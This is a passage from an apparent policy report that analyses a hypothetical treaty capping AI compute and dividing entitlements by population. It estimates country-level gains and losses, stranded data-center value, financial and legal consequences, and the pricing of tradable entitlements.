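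Singapore would overtake the United States in proportional loss once it held about 244,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the world's stock. The Emirates would do so at about 478,000, or 2.4%. A country that wants to be a regional hub could plausibly reach either threshold, and the campus planned in Abu Dhabi would be many times larger than both. Malaysia would need 7.5% of the world's compute because it has more people, but it has less than 2% according to the electricity data.

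The results also depend on how the treaty treats blocs and territories. Ireland alone is due 12,900 H100-equivalents, enough for a data center of about 13 megawatts. If the European Union pooled its entitlements, Ireland could host far more, provided that other members gave up their share. Hong Kong would be due 17,800 if the treaty counted it separately. If the 600,000 Nvidia chips reportedly in storage there counted as Hong Kong's, it would lose 97% of its holdings. If they were added to China's 2 million instead, China's gain would fall from 1.4 million to about 0.8 million.

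### How far the ranking depends on the holdings data

The American loss is nearly the same whichever estimate is used. The customs records give the United States 72% of the world's compute. According to 何, Epoch AI had earlier put the figure at about 75% for the end of 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, gives 77.6%. The loss is 94.2% with the lowest of these estimates and 94.6% with the highest. Even if the United States held half of the world's compute, it would lose 92%.

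China's gain is much less secure because it depends on which estimate of China's compute is used. If China has 10% of the world's compute, it gains 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If it has 10.8%, as in Visuals for Humans' map, it gains 1.2 million. If it has 15%, as in Epoch AI's May 2025 cluster count, it gains 0.4 million, or 13% of what it holds. Uncertainty about smuggling alone moves the gain between about 0.6 and 1.9 million. China would lose compute if its share exceeded 17%, its share of the world's population. It has about 18% of the world's chips, so it would lose slightly under a treaty that counted chips instead of compute.

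The European Union's share of compute is so close to its share of population that whether it gains or loses depends on the source. MUFG puts its compute share just below 5%, against a population share of 5.4%, so it would gain about 80,000 H100-equivalents. But MUFG follows the cluster data, which leave only 10% of compute for everyone outside the United States and China, while the customs records leave 18%. If the Union has half of that 18%, the same proportion as in MUFG's chart, it holds 9% and would lose 40% of its compute. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, given how little compute the cluster data show in Germany and France.

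Counting chips by owner instead of location raises the American share to at least 74%, or 14.8 million H100-equivalents, and widens the gap from −13.56 million to about −13.96 million.

This extra 0.4 million has to be subtracted from the holdings of other countries, which could turn some hosts from losers into winners. If Malaysia has 350,000 H100-equivalents on its soil, the most that the electricity data allow, it loses 262,000 when chips are counted by location. But if foreign companies own more than three-quarters of those chips, Malaysian owners hold fewer than 88,000, and Malaysia becomes a winner. For Singapore to become one, foreigners would have to own more than 96% of the 400,000 on its territory. A host whose own companies bought the hardware would remain a loser whether chips are counted by location or by ownership.

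Nobody can yet say which host countries would switch between winning and losing under the ownership count, because Epoch AI's ownership data cover large American companies and Chinese customers but don't list Malaysian or Singaporean owners separately. If Malaysia won under that count, its entitlement would exceed the compute its own companies hold, but the foreign-owned data centers there would have to fit within another country's allowance, most likely the American one.

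A count based on the models each country has produced would give even more extreme results. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. By that measure, almost every other country starts close to zero and gains nearly its full entitlement. The European Union goes from roughly even to a clear winner, and the host states all win because renting out data centers doesn't count as producing models.

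Negotiators might compare entitlements with only the chips that countries use for training. If training takes a fifth of the hardware in every country, a cap at today's level of training would be 4 million H100-equivalents. Every amount in the table would be a fifth as large, and the percentages would stay the same. But if the United States had 85% of the world's training compute, its concentration ratio would be 20 and its loss would be 95%.

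### What a tighter cap changes

The calculations so far set the cap equal to the existing stock of chips. A government that wanted to slow AI down would set it lower, which would turn some winners into losers. Halving the cap to 10 million H100-equivalents would halve every country's entitlement without changing how many chips it holds. China would be entitled to 1.7 million but still hold 2 million, so its gain of 1.4 million would become a loss of 0.3 million. The United Kingdom would also become a loser, by about 16,000.

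Each country has a break-even cap, at which its entitlement exactly equals its holdings. Setting C × pᵢ / P equal to hᵢ and solving for the cap C gives:

C*ᵢ = hᵢ ÷ (pᵢ / P)

A country neither wins nor loses when the cap equals its holdings divided by its population share. For China, that is 2 million divided by 0.17, or about 11.8 million. China wins under any higher cap and loses under any lower one.

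| Country or region | Holdings (millions) | Break-even cap (millions) | Gap at a cap of 20 million (millions) | Gap at a cap of 10 million (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 342 | −13.6 | −14.0 |
| European Union | 1.0–1.8 | 19–33 | −0.7 to +0.1 | −1.3 to −0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 | 12 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| China | 2.0 | 11.8 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| India | at most 0.3 | at most 1.7 | at least +3.3 | at least +1.5 |
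| Sub-Saharan Africa | at most 0.2 | at most 1.3 | at least +3.0 | at least +1.4 |

India and sub-Saharan Africa would still gain, though much less, if negotiators cut the cap by 90%, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Every million removed from the cap reduces India's entitlement by 178,000 and China's by 170,000, but the United States' by only 42,000. Once a treaty has fixed equal division, the United States, which has the most hardware, therefore has little left to lose from a stricter cap, while the most populous countries give up the most training rights.

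A fixed cap also becomes tighter as the industry keeps building. A cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, set to match the total at the end of 2025, would have equalled only about half of the estimated stock by the end of September 2026. If China had kept its 10% share of that larger stock, it would have held about 4 million against an entitlement of 3.4 million, going from winner to loser in nine months under the same treaty.

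The United States could keep all 14.4 million of its H100-equivalents in training only if the cap were at least about 342 million, 17 times the illustrative stock. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world would reach that total about three years after the end of 2025. For the American fleet to fit within the country's population share at that point, American companies would have to add nothing to it while everyone else built the other 328 million.

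## Estimating how much capacity would be stranded

A country that loses training rights would not have to switch off an equal number of chips, because chips that run finished models (inference) don't need an entitlement. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, China's entitlement is 0.3 million smaller than its holdings, but if half its chips run finished models, it would idle nothing. The amount left idle depends on the entitlement, how much of a country's hardware trains models, and how much extra inference customers would pay for.

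### From the gap to idle chips

The calculation has two steps:

surplusᵢ = tᵢ × hᵢ − eᵢ

strandedᵢ = surplusᵢ − aᵢ

Here tᵢ is the share of country i's compute that trains models, and aᵢ is the part of the surplus that inference absorbs. Holdings (hᵢ) and entitlement (eᵢ) are defined as before. Neither result can fall below zero, because a country with more rights than training chips has no surplus.

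If half of all compute trains models, in line with the roughly even split between research and inference that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives for OpenAI in 2025, the United States would have 7.2 million of its 14.4 million H100-equivalents in training. Its share by population would be 0.42 million, so American companies would have to convert or idle the other 6.78 million, or 94% of the country's training compute. China would have 1 million in training and a population share of 1.7 million.

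In this example a cap of 10 million doesn't by itself cut the world's training, because training already uses 10 million, half of the world's 20 million. The American surplus comes entirely from dividing the cap by population. Training would still fall at first, because the countries that receive the rights lack the chips to use them. If those countries kept half of their compute in training, the world's training total would drop from 10 million to about 3.2 million.

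Training probably uses less than half of the American fleet as a whole. The five leading developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. If training took only half of that, and all of it was in the United States, the surplus would be about 2.6 million. The true surplus is probably between that and 6.8 million.

The amount stranded also depends on what the treaty counts as training. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as it had earlier found for OpenAI. The rest went largely to experiments. If the cap covered only final runs, the American surplus would be below 3.2 million even if half of all compute went to research and training.

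A cap on all AI compute would strand much more capacity. Every chip would need an entitlement, so t would equal 1 and a country couldn't switch its excess chips to inference. Its whole loss under equal division would be stranded.

| Country or region | Surplus, 10 million cap on training (millions) | Stranded, 20 million cap on all compute (millions) | Stranded, 10 million cap on all compute (millions) |
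|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.8 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| European Union | 0–0.4 | 0–0.7 | 0.5–1.3 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows chips that would have to be used for other work, while the other two show chips that would sit idle unless their owners could buy rights abroad.

### How much of the surplus inference could absorb

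Converting the whole American surplus would raise the country's inference capacity from 7.2 million to about 14 million H100-equivalents. Prices in 2026 suggest that many customers want more capacity. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. IntuitionLabs found that list prices were still rising at several providers in October.

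However, a cap would eliminate some of this demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the surge in chip demand to open models and Anthropic's products, but also to AI laboratories that had just raised capital, and laboratories spend part of their capital on training.

A stronger reason to expect conversion is that a chip costs very little to run once it has been bought. In its model of a one-gigawatt American data center, Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those figures, the power for one H100-equivalent costs about 7 cents an hour on Nvidia's newer GB200 chip and 12 cents on an H100. An owner would gain by renting out a chip at almost any price above the cost of power, staff and maintenance. A cap on training alone would therefore leave few chips idle, and its cost would mainly be lower rents.

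Those lower rents would also reduce income for companies whose chips had never been used for training. If the rent fell from $2.35 an hour back to $1.70 and chips were busy 70% of the time, the owners of 14 million H100-equivalents would lose about $56 billion a year. Their customers would gain the same amount, though long contracts would delay much of the change.

If American inference grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent pace for compute as a whole, it would fill the surplus and need all 14 million after about eight months, provided nobody installed new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports even faster growth in compute spending at Anthropic (fourfold a year) and OpenAI (threefold), although both figures include training.

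The hardest part to judge is whether demand would keep growing like this. Customers buy more inference partly because each new model can do more, and a rule that cut American training by 94% would slow that improvement. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029, but that projection assumes no training cap.

Operators routinely move chips from training to inference. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data center economics, assumes that they use new chips for training at nearly full capacity and later move them to inference, where use falls below 70%. A treaty would make them switch sooner.

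Some training clusters would still be hard to convert to inference. Their costly networks link thousands of chips, and much inference doesn't need such networks. Clusters with specialized chips may also have few other potential tenants. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic could run its Claude models on them, but a new tenant would first have to adapt its software.

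### What the hardware is worth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and everything else, including the building, electrical equipment, labor and land, accounts for $14 billion. A gigawatt can run about 546,000 GB200 chips, each equal to 2.53 H100s, or 1.38 million H100-equivalents. New hardware therefore costs about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, and everything else adds about $10,000.

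An actual H100 costs more than that. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page from a chip rental company, lists single cards at $25,000 to $35,000, without a server. Newer chips do the same amount of computation for less money, so the GB200 price is the better one to use for a fleet.

| Case for the United States | H100-equivalents (millions) | Hardware at new prices | Hardware after depreciation | Sites at new prices |
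|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, low training share | 2.6 | $58 billion | $46 billion | $26 billion |
| Training cap, half of compute in training | 6.8 | $149 billion | $118 billion | $68 billion |
| 20 million cap on all compute | 13.6 | $298 billion | $236 billion | $136 billion |
| 10 million cap on all compute | 14.0 | $308 billion | $243 billion | $140 billion |

The depreciated figures assume that hardware loses value evenly over five years. Because the world's stock has grown about 2.6-fold a year, the average chip is only about a year old and keeps about 79% of its value. The dispute over service life therefore has a limited effect on the estimate. A three-year life would lower the $118 billion in the second row to $100 billion, and a six-year life would raise it to $123 billion.

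Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that the large cloud companies used to write off servers over three or four years and now take five or six. The investor Michael Burry accuses them of overstating their profits this way by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because a server's useful life depends on how long each company plans to keep it. In early 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some equipment from six years to five and took a charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early. A write-off of $118 billion would be more than a hundred times that charge.

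Chips seldom wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a university cluster that replaced 0.82% of its H100s a year, and notes that Google shut down its last P100s nine years after their launch, although they still worked. Chips become obsolete as better ones arrive, even if they stand idle.

Buildings and power connections keep their value longer than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a twelve-year life for a site and new chips every four years. If a cap on all compute shut down 13.6 million H100-equivalents for four years and then lapsed, the $298 billion of hardware would be worth little, but two-thirds of the sites' working life, worth about $90 billion, would remain. A site with power is also hard to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million. Other industries could use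 some of the generators, turbines and transformers. According to estimates by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, generators and turbines account for about 6% of a data center's cost and transformers for 5%.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) has newer figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for the year and spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. Not all of this is for AI. The $149 billion of surplus hardware equals about two months of the four companies' capital spending. Closing 13.6 million H100-equivalents and their sites would write off the equivalent of about six months.

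### Errors that inflate or shrink the estimate

Counting planned sites can easily overstate stranded capacity, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Adding a year's capital spending to the value of the chip stock at the end of that year also counts the chips bought that year twice.

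Sales figures also include hardware that isn't running yet. Counting only the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025 would reduce the American surplus from 6.8 million to between 3.9 and 5.3 million. An estimate for late 2026 would be higher, at about 14 million, assuming a world stock of about 40 million and the same 10 million cap.

Valuing old chips at their purchase price is a subtler error. A company may have paid $30,000 for an H100 three years ago, but the same computing power now costs $22,000 new. Depreciating that price evenly over five years would value the three-year-old chip at about $8,800. During a shortage that is too low, because renting the chip out at $2.35 an hour with 70% use would bring in about $14,400 in one year.

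In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) explains the discrepancy by separating several measures of a chip's value, including what the company paid for it, what it will earn in the company's own business, what a buyer would pay and what equal capacity would cost today. A training cap would change what the chip can earn and, if many owners sold at once, what a buyer would pay. US accounting rules require a write-down only when the undiscounted cash expected from a group of assets falls below the group's book value. A company that moved its chips to inference might therefore lose a lot of profit without reporting a write-down.

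### Who would bear the loss

The hyperscalers own most of the chips, but the companies that rent them would bear some of the first losses. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Unless its contracts release it if the law changes, OpenAI would have to keep paying for clusters it could no longer use for training. If it could not pay, the cloud companies would bear the loss.

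Those companies also lease data centers. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a count by the rating agency Moody's, which found that the five largest American hyperscalers owed $969 billion in future data center lease payments at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on their balance sheets. Some leases include a residual-value guarantee, under which the tenant pays the landlord if the property is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. Meta has given one for $28 billion. A cap on all compute would make such guarantees expensive at a time when the tenants had less income to pay them.

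Chipmakers would lose orders. American buyers took roughly 8.6 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, worth about $190 billion at $22,000 each. If they stopped buying for eight months while inference grew enough to use the surplus chips, their suppliers could lose around $250 billion in sales, more than twice the depreciated value of the surplus. The suppliers would have no claim on anyone for those sales, because the chips would not have been ordered.

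The effect on a host town would depend largely on which cap governments choose, because a converted site would keep employing people and paying taxes, while a closed one would not. According to Epoch AI's cost model, most states already exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and many large sites pay reduced property tax, so a town might have less revenue to lose than the size of the buildings suggests. The local utility could be left with lines and power plants built for a customer that no longer needs them, and might try to recover the cost from households.

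### Whether the damage would spread

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

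A loss of $118 billion looks manageable next to $4 trillion, and even the $434 billion of hardware and sites that a 20 million cap on all compute would close is about a tenth of that total. The greater danger is to expected income. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and a treaty would make them do so immediately. The companies also have less spare cash than they once did. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five largest was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

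Shareholders would be the first to lose money. The Bank of England's earlier article *All chips in!* reports that AI stocks make up roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those stocks fell by 20%, the index would lose about 9% even if every other share held steady.

According to Morningstar, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, and prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England judged that spillovers to other markets had been limited. That is more reassuring about a sudden fall in prices than about a treaty, because investors buy after a fall if they expect a recovery, and a permanent cap would give them less reason to expect one. A training-only cap would probably cause a severe fall in technology shares without a banking crisis. A cap on all compute, imposed at once,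 could plausibly cause a banking crisis, since it would stop the income that services the debt. The fall in investment would benefit other borrowers if, as the Bank thinks possible, AI spending is pushing up interest rates worldwide.

### Claims for compensation

American owners would probably sue. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A training cap would let owners keep their chips, so they would have to argue that the cap was severe enough to amount to a taking. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have weighed the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

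There is a close precedent for denying chip owners compensation. In 1942 the US government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to war work. The mine owners demanded compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused it, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. Chip owners would have an even weaker claim under a training-only cap, because chips that earn money from inference keep much of their value.

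A cap on all compute would give owners a stronger claim to compensation, but they could still lose. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government must normally pay when a regulation removes all economic use of land. The Court added that owners of movable property should be aware that new rules might make it worthless. Servers are movable, and a data center building usually has some other use. Congress could still choose to pay, and might need to if it wanted the companies' consent.

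An American company could use an investment treaty against a foreign government but not against its own, because these treaties protect foreign investors. The free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore lets investors take a host government to arbitration, so an American owner of a Singaporean data center might claim that the cap amounted to expropriation. Under many recent American agreements, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is expropriation only in rare circumstances, which would favor the host government.

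Governments sometimes settle anyway. After Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, the Swedish utility Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim and sued in German courts. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, and Vattenfall dropped its case. States that sign a compute treaty could agree to bar such claims, but an investor from a country outside the treaty could still bring one.

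## Pricing the transfers if entitlements can be sold

If governments may sell their entitlements, the chips can stay where they are, and users can pay for the right to run them. Suppose the cap covers all compute and equals the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Each year, American users would then have to buy the right to run 13.56 million H100-equivalents to maintain their current use. Countries with more entitlement than hardware would together have exactly enough surplus to supply every buyer.

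The countries that receive entitlements under the division by population would then be paid by whoever buys them to use the compute. Bornstein and Bedi note that the carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea give companies free allowances, partly to keep them from moving to places with laxer rules. Dividing compute entitlements equally per person would give most of them to countries with little AI industry, so most of the payments would cross borders.

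The table uses two assumed prices, $1,000 and $10,000 for the right to run one H100-equivalent for a year.

| Country or region | Entitlement traded (millions) | At $1,000 | At $10,000 | Per resident, low and high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | buys 13.56 | pays $14 billion | pays $136 billion | pays $39 or $389 |
| India | sells 3.26–3.56 | receives $3.3–3.6 billion | receives $33–36 billion | receives about $2.30 or $23 |
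| Sub-Saharan Africa | sells 3.0–3.2 | receives $3.0–3.2 billion | receives $30–32 billion | receives about $2.30 or $23 |
| China | sells 1.4 | receives $1.4 billion | receives $14 billion | receives $1 or $10 |

Any country, rich or poor, that sold its whole entitlement would receive 1/415 of the price per resident, or about $24 at the high price.

At the low price, the money would hardly matter. India would receive less than 0.1% of its national income of roughly $4 trillion, and sub-Saharan Africa about 0.15% of roughly $2 trillion. At the high price, sub-Saharan Africa would gain about 1.5% of its income, a little less than the roughly $36 billion of direct aid that OECD donor governments gave the region in 2023, before the recent cuts. India would gain about 0.8%, or a quarter of what Indians working abroad send home. The effect would be largest in the poorest countries. In Malawi,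 where the average income is around $500 a year, $24 a head would add nearly 5%.

For the United States, $136 billion is about a fifth of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues forecast the largest technology companies will spend on compute clusters in 2026. At the low price, the transfer would cost 2% of that forecast spending.

### What a buyer would pay

Nobody sells a right to run AI chips today, so the nearest evidence of its price is the rent on the chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals for mid-October, and $2.74 an hour comes to about $24,000 for a full year. Rather than leave an H100 idle, its owner would pay up to that rent, minus running costs, for the right to run it. Electricity costs about $1,000 a year, so the most an owner would pay is about $23,000 a year, or somewhat less after staff and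 maintenance.

A company that hasn't bought its chips yet could afford less. If customers rented its hardware 70% of the time, and it spread the cost of the chips over five years and the site over twelve, it would have about $11,000 a year left for the entitlement, before paying staff and interest.

Both assumed prices are therefore affordable, but the actual price would depend on whether chips or entitlements were scarcer. With 20 million of each, neither is clearly scarcer, and the price could settle almost anywhere below the ceiling. But the stock of chips has probably doubled since the end of 2025. If the cap stayed at 20 million, there would be two chips for each entitlement, and chip owners would bid the price up toward the ceiling. At $23,000, keeping 14.4 million H100-equivalents running in the United States would cost over $300 billion a year. The owners of those chips would bear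 most of this cost, because owners of idle chips would be bidding for the same fixed number of entitlements.

A cap on training alone would produce much lower prices, at least at first. Because inference would need no entitlement, a buyer would pay only for the extra profit from training. If training takes half of the world's compute, a training cap of 20 million entitlements would leave 10 million unused, and the price would be close to zero. A cap of 10 million would match existing demand and leave the United States 6.8 million short, but the price would still start low and rise only as developers wanted to train more. A treaty that capped only training could disappoint countries that had signed it for the money.

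Negotiators could not look up the price in advance, because today's compute rents come from a market without a cap, and the cap would change what customers want to rent. Even today's rents are uncertain, since EconoTimes found a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in the same week that completed rentals cost $2.74. In China, deals are scattered and actual prices are hard to see, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

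Entitlements would also be worth different amounts on different chips. On November 28, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour and an H200 at $6.88. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has more memory. On these figures, an entitlement would earn its user about $34,000 a year more on an H200. The exact difference is unreliable because the H200 price had jumped almost 15% in a week. Still, buyers would clearly favor chips with strengths that the treaty does not count.

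### Using the entitlement at home

A recipient can use its entitlement at home, host foreign-owned chips under it, lease it out, or leave it unused. Using it at home requires hardware, a site and a lot of electricity.

| Country or region | Entitlement (millions) | Power at 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent | Power with GB200 chips | Cost of the missing chips and sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.56 | 5.0 GW | 2.9 GW | $104–114 billion |
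| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.2 | 4.5 GW | 2.6 GW | $96–102 billion |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 0.8 GW | 0.5 GW | $12–19 billion |
| Brazil | 0.52 | 0.7 GW | 0.4 GW | $10–16 billion |

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts suits a data center full of H100s. It agrees with *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which gives 130 to 180 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts each. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs less electricity for the same computation, about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent including cooling, based on Epoch AI's figures. With GB200s, India would need about 3 gigawatts instead of 5.

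India has more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it could supply either amount. Nigeria would find it much harder, because its entitlement would take at least a tenth of the 4 to 5 gigawatts its national grid usually delivers. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a government would have to justify connecting a data center before them.

Export controls could also restrict how countries use their entitlements. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that Brazil and Mexico could import enough hardware to train their own models without triggering export limits. But the study considers clusters well below a proposed ceiling of 50,000 GPUs, and Brazil's entitlement is about ten times that ceiling. At that scale, the United States would have a say in whether Brazil could use its share. The study names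 efficient hardware and, for larger clusters, electricity grid upgrades as more serious bottlenecks than export limits.

A country can have an AI industry without using its whole entitlement. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster costs $3–5 billion. Such a cluster would use 3% of India's entitlement if built with H100s and 7% if built with GB200s. The same study reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined government can build something like last year's best model, even if it never catches up. India could reserve enough of its entitlement for a few such clusters and lease out the rest. At $10,000 per H100-equivalent, one year's lease income would pay for at least six clusters, but at $1,000 it might not pay for one.

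### Hosting foreign chips

The second choice is to invite foreign companies to build data centers and run them under the host's entitlement. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) used a trade model of 85 countries to test whether poor countries with cheap electricity are well placed to do this.

The model in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) calculates what an hour of computing would cost in each country from the prices of hardware, electricity and buildings. It then adds the costs of selling to a foreign customer, including a "sovereignty premium" for buyers who distrust the country where their data and programs would run. In the model, training can be sold anywhere, while inference loses some of its value with distance because users wait longer for answers.

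Production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells at much the same price everywhere, so cheap electricity saves little. Higher financing costs can outweigh that saving. If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, its costs rise by about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Once Lokshin adds the sovereignty premium, nearly all exports from developing countries to rich ones disappear.

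Actual investment fits the model fairly well. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, yet it has 5 megawatts of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries despite middling costs, and Google alone has committed $15 billion to India. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) also links skilled workers, few regulatory obstacles and low risk to success in selling cloud services.

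A global cap would change Lokshin's calculation, because a host could offer investors something they could not get for free at home. The financing penalty of $0.29 an hour comes to about $2,500 a year. Giving investors a free entitlement would more than offset that penalty if entitlements sold for $10,000, but not if they sold for $1,000. The free entitlement would be a subsidy, since the host would give up the money it could have earned by leasing it, and it would not reduce distrust.

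Delay could be just as costly. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), doubling electricity prices would cost an American data center less than opening a year late. A host that needed three years to build a power line might therefore lose the investment to one that charged more for its entitlement but had power ready.

Hosting brings some jobs and tax revenue but may bring little control. Leicht, in *The Future of AI Export Deals*, notes that the "sovereign" compute OpenAI offers foreign governments still depends on maintenance and a continued supply of models from abroad. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a region with enough power and suitable sites may be unable to run its own AI work if outsiders own or govern the equipment. Growiec and colleagues add that when foreigners own the capital, the income it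 earns leaves the country.

### Leasing, or leaving it unused

Leasing is the easiest choice, since it requires only a contract and an entry in the treaty's register. Kyrgyzstan, with some seven million people, would be due about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Running them at home would take 14 to 24 megawatts, several times the country's current data center capacity. Leasing them out at $10,000 each per year would bring in $170 million a year and require no new buildings. For most small and poor countries, leasing would be the sensible way to start.

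A government might still leave its entitlement unused because it thinks AI is dangerous or wants to drive up the price. If India withheld its surplus of at least 3.26 million, world compute would fall by about 16%, and India would forgo about $33 billion a year at the high price. Other sellers would benefit because buyers would compete for the remaining entitlements. If the treaty let India save its entitlements for later years, India could release several years' worth at once and push world compute above the intended limit, so unused entitlements would have to expire.

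### Where the market could let sellers down

The main buyers would be the five American companies that own most of the world's compute. They would face more than a hundred selling governments, many short of cash, and could wait until one sold cheaply. The US government could help the buyers by linking leases to chip exports. That threat is credible. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened its controls.

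Sellers could respond by auctioning their entitlements together. India would have about a quarter of what the United States needs to buy, and India and sub-Saharan Africa together would have almost half. The treaty could also set a floor price, as California does in its carbon auctions, and refuse to register any lease below it. A floor of $2,500 would guarantee India about $8 billion a year if all its entitlements sold. If the floor were too high, some entitlements would go unsold and earn nothing. Neither measure would stop the United States from asking for favors outside the market.

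Another weakness is that the money is allocated by population but goes to governments. A ruler could spend it on the army or move it abroad, as some rulers of oil states have done. The treaty could require governments to pay the money out to residents, as Plan A does with its permit revenue. Growiec and colleagues find that such a scheme works like a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and that it is harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies must buy the permit before they build. India already pays many benefits straight into bank accounts and could distribute $23 a person this way, but at $2.30 a person, the cost of making the payments could use up much of the money. The larger difficulty is that governments have less reason to sign the treaty if they cannot spend the money themselves.

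Countries might also sell too early. Suppose India sold its surplus permanently when a year's use cost $1,000. A buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay about $10,000 for each H100-equivalent, and India would receive $33 billion once. If the yearly price later rose to $10,000, India would be giving up $33 billion every year. Something similar happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them for a few dollars.

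The remedy is to allow leases but not permanent sales. Growiec and colleagues similarly argue that giving every person a stake in the economy's capital would no longer reduce inequality if people could sell their stakes or accumulate other people's. But a company won't build a site meant to last twelve years if it may lose the right to run it after one, so it would offer less for a short lease. A reasonable compromise would be leases of about four years, roughly the working life of a generation of chips, with a rent that followed the market price.

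The most serious objection is that trading defeats the aim of spreading AI capability. If every recipient leased out its surplus, the United States would still run 72% of the world's compute, and the poor countries would have more money but no more AI than before. Supporters can reply that leases end, so a country could earn income while it built power plants and trained engineers, then take back part of its entitlement when it was ready. This is a good answer for India, which could realistically build large clusters within a few years, but it is weak for Malawi.

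Unlike the buyer of a carbon permit, a tenant that trains a model under a four-year lease keeps the model after the lease ends, along with everything its engineers learned. To share in those lasting benefits, sellers could ask for part of the rent in kind, such as computing time, places for their researchers or the right to run the finished model on their own hardware. Buyers would probably offer computing time fairly readily, because it costs them little more than the market rent. They would resist handing over the model, since a copy could compete with the services whose revenue pays for the lease.

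## Judging the shift in power between states

The United States now holds about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute were divided equally per person, China would be entitled to about four times as much as the United States, and India to slightly more than China. The table's last column shows how many large training runs, of 10²⁷ FLOP each, a year's entitlement would cover under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents.

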